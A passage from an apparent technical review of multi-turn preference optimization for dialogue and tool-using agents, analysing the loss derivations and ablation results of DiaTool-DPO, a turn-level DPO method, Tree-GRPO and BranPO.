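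The trained coach, a 32-billion-parameter model, averaged 4.24 across four types of simulated client. GPT-5.5 with the scoring rules in its prompt averaged 3.99, and the coach before DPO averaged 2.77. A motivational-interviewing practitioner who did not see the judge's choices agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs, which were drawn from those with the largest score gaps. In a separate test against one difficult client model, the coach scored 4.25 when the client had trained alongside it and 3.10 when the client had stayed fixed during training. That result supports training the client, but it does not test whether cancellation helped, because both versions used pairs with shared histories.

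### Whole dialogues with a shared opening

DiaTool-DPO teaches a model when to ask for missing information, when to call a tool and when to decline because no suitable tool exists. Suppose a user asks for a flight without giving a date. In the preferred dialogue, the model asks for the date, and in the rejected one, it invents a date and calls the booking tool. Jung and colleagues built 16,794 such pairs by modifying an existing dataset with GPT-4-turbo. The two dialogues in a pair share the opening request and the list of tools, but later user messages can differ.

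They see this as a departure from ordinary DPO because the dataset has no separate prompt field. But for complete dialogues with deterministic transitions, the shared opening serves as the prompt, even if one dialogue is longer than the other.

Jung and colleagues instead adopt DMPO's claim that length weights are necessary to cancel the partition function. With turns numbered from one, their loss is

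−log σ( sum of (φ_t/ψ) ℓ_t on the preferred side − sum of (φ_t/ψ) ℓ_t on the rejected side − ρ ),

where φ_t = (1 − γ^(T−t+1)) / (1 − γ^T), ψ is the sum of φ_t over the dialogue's T turns, and ρ is a constant margin. They mask the user's messages. Dividing by ψ makes the weights in each dialogue add up to one, so that the longer dialogue does not gain an advantage from its length. This step is a practical adjustment and does not come from the normalizer argument.

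The printed φ_t also omits the factor γ^(t−1) that appears in DMPO's weights. In a four-turn dialogue with γ = 0.5, it gives weights of 1, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.53, so late turns count for much more than in DMPO. The ordinary penalty on the policy requires equal weights, which neither formula gives.

Their ablation tests the length weights directly. All the models start from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, and the scores are the share of correct responses on a Korean benchmark:

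| Training | Asking for missing information | Declining without a suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| DPO with φ | 0.778 | 0.870 |
| DPO with φ and ψ | 0.833 | 0.870 |
| DPO with φ and ρ | 0.778 | 0.913 |
| DPO with φ, ψ and ρ | 0.917 | 0.913 |

Adding only φ, the term that supposedly cancels the normalizer, did not help. This agrees with SDPO's comparison, where DMPO and the equal-weight loss scored almost the same. Jung and colleagues suggest that φ matters less here because the benchmark scores each turn separately, so early errors do not accumulate. A simpler explanation, based on the telescoping identity, is that the shared opening had already canceled the normalizer. The evidence is weak either way, because each result comes from a single run and the test set seems small. Every score in the first column is a multiple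 of 1/36, which suggests 36 test items, so the drop from 0.806 to 0.778 would be one extra mistake.

Random user replies are less of a problem for this dataset than for methods that compare outcomes, because its labels are set by a rule fixed in advance: asking for a missing date is better than inventing one, however the user responds. In this respect, the label resembles a judgment of regret. The rule also covers the 1,129 pairs in which the rejected dialogue stops after an inappropriate tool call, before any result arrives. If the labels instead compared rewards earned so far, the value of that last state would remain in the comparison.

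### A loss that compares turns from different states

Truong and colleagues train the planning component of an agent that answers questions with search engines and Python code. For each query, the agent makes four independent runs of at most three turns each. GPT-4o judges the final answers, and small penalties apply to extra turns and tool calls. The highest- and lowest-scoring runs form a pair.

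Their trajectory-level loss is the multi-turn DPO loss. They derive it by treating a whole run as one answer to the query, and Z cancels because both runs answer the same query. Their formula for the probability of a run also includes factors for the tool outputs, for a component that checks whether the agent has enough evidence, and for one that writes the final answer. Training changes none of these, so they drop out of the log-ratio. (The printed preference formula multiplies rewards by β, which would put β² in the loss, but this affects only the scale.)

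The derivation treats a conversation as one action, so the resulting loss is exact only if the planner's turns determine the rest of the run. Truong and colleagues set the temperature of the language models inside the tools to zero, which removes deliberate sampling. But three of the five tools search the web or Wikipedia, where results can change between runs.

They argue that this loss gives every turn in a run the same credit, so they add a turn-level loss. An algorithm matches turns from the two runs, favoring those with the same action, the same tool and similar words in memory. For a matched turn a⁺ at state s⁺ in the better run and a⁻ at state s⁻ in the worse one, the loss is

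−log σ( ℓ(a⁺|s⁺) − ℓ(a⁻|s⁻) ),

averaged over the matches. The two states generally differ, so V(s⁺) − V(s⁻) is missing if the labels reflect rewards. The values cannot telescope either, because the loss applies the logistic function to each match separately. Truong and colleagues avoid the question by defining the preference probability directly instead of deriving it from rewards.

The regret model would justify comparing turns from different states only if the labels identified the better decision. Here the labels come from the final scores, so a mistake in the better run counts as a preferred turn even if the agent had to correct it later.

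Nevertheless, the turn-level loss improved the results considerably. These are accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of multi-step search questions, a benchmark for general assistants and a mathematics competition:

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
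| With the turn-level loss | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| With extra weight on pairs the model ranks wrongly | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

The loss with uncancelled values helped much more than the one without them. One reason may be that β was only 0.001. At this β, the soft values for success rates of 80% and 1% under the reference policy differ by only 0.004, compared with 0.44 at β = 0.1. This difference is tiny next to the reward gap of 1 between a right and a wrong answer.

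A small β also keeps the logistic function close to one half. Even if the two turns' log-probabilities relative to the reference policy differ by 100, the predicted preference is only 52.5%. Each update therefore raises the preferred turn's probability and lowers the other's with nearly constant strength, whether or not the loss includes the right constant. So the experiment shows that comparing similar turns can work in practice, but not that a leftover normalizer would be harmless at the larger values of β common in DPO.

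### The analogy between branched reinforcement learning and DPO

Tree-GRPO builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at a question and reinforces each according to how its reward compares with the group's average. Ji and colleagues first generate complete runs, then restart them from randomly chosen intermediate steps. They compare rewards within each tree of runs and across the trees for a question.

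Their formula for the probability of a run includes the probability of each tool output. Their proof of a link to DPO does not. It assumes that exactly two continuations are possible from a branch point, a winning one and a losing one, with

p(win) = 1 − p(loss) = product of π(step | history) over the winning steps.

Each step contains the model's turn and a tool output, but the product includes only the model's probabilities. Suppose the model has only one available action, after which a tool returns a useful or a useless result with equal probability. The model takes that action with probability 1, so the product is 1 for each continuation, and the two sum to 2 instead of 1. Including the tool's probabilities gives each continuation the correct value of 0.5.

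The omission affects the gradient less. Tool probabilities do not depend on the model's parameters, so they contribute nothing to the gradient of a log-probability. If training masks the tool outputs, both DPO and Tree-GRPO still raise the probability of the winning turns and lower that of the losing turns. According to the proof, the two updates differ only in the weight they give to the difference between the log-probability gradients of the winning and losing turns, and tool probabilities can change that weight. Truong and colleagues prove a similar result for whole runs directly from the gradients, so they need not assume that only two continuations exist.

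But the two methods can push the policy in the same direction and still have different optima. In the earlier example of two replies that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy settles at a probability of 0.69 for the better reply, while reinforcement learning on the average reward, without a penalty, keeps raising that probability towards 1.

The DPO formula in Ji and colleagues' proof also omits the reference policy, so the proof does not cover whether Z cancels. Tree-GRPO does not need Z to cancel, because it trains on rewards directly instead of inferring them from log-ratios.

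BranPO starts from a finished run and resamples its last part, moving the restart point further back if necessary, until it finds a continuation with the opposite outcome. Zhao and colleagues write the update for the part after the branch as proportional to

∇ log π(C⁺|B) − ∇ log π(C⁻|B),

where B is the shared prefix and C⁺ and C⁻ are the successful and failed continuations. This expression has no separate factor for observations either. It is correct as a gradient if π(C|B) covers only the model's turns, and Zhao and colleagues do say that they apply the learning signal to the actions.

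Random observations would still affect which branches are selected. If the model succeeds 90% of the time from some state, four new attempts include at least one failure 34% of the time. With a fixed search index, that failure must come from something the model did differently, but with a live search engine, it might come only from worse search results. If BranPO then keeps one success and one failure, the prefix gets an average reward of 0.5, although its true success rate is 90%.

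Most of BranPO's experiments use fixed collections of documents. Zhao and colleagues found that 32 attempts from the same late state solved 10–25% more questions than a single attempt, so the model's later choices often decide the outcome. On four sets of multi-step questions, BranPO's answers were exactly correct 42.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for Tree-GRPO. With a harder training set and the same 7-billion-parameter model, BranPO's average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 55.6, compared with 52.8 for GRPO without branching and 52.5 for Tree-GRPO. A shared prefix alone therefore did not guarantee an improvement.

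### Testing the starting state and random replies separately

None of the experiments described here varies the starting state and the randomness of replies independently. Ji and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a longer shared prefix. With a budget equal to eight complete runs per question, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 31.4 on multi-step questions when all runs were independent. With branched runs, it averaged 33.4 when runs were compared across all the trees for a question and 34.6 when they were compared only within each tree. The last two scores come from the same sampling scheme, so the difference between them suggests a modest benefit from comparing runs with a longer common history. But all the runs being compared begin with the same question, and the method has no normalizer to cancel.

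Ji and colleagues also used both a fixed document index and live web search. The two settings differed in their questions, training data and limits on tool calls, so we cannot tell from the results what effect random observations had. The *SafeBranch* and REFUEL experiments do not separate the two conditions either.

Researchers could test this directly by training the same model with the multi-turn DPO loss on four datasets. Two would use a simulated user that gives one fixed reply to each history and model turn, and two would use sampled replies. In each setting, one dataset would pair continuations from the same state, and the other would pair continuations from states of different difficulty. The two datasets in each setting would need similar numbers of turns and pairs, and labels drawn from total rewards with Bradley-Terry probabilities. On a task small enough to compute the soft values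 exactly, researchers could compare each trained policy with the optimum and measure how much of the error came from V at the start and how much from the value innovations.
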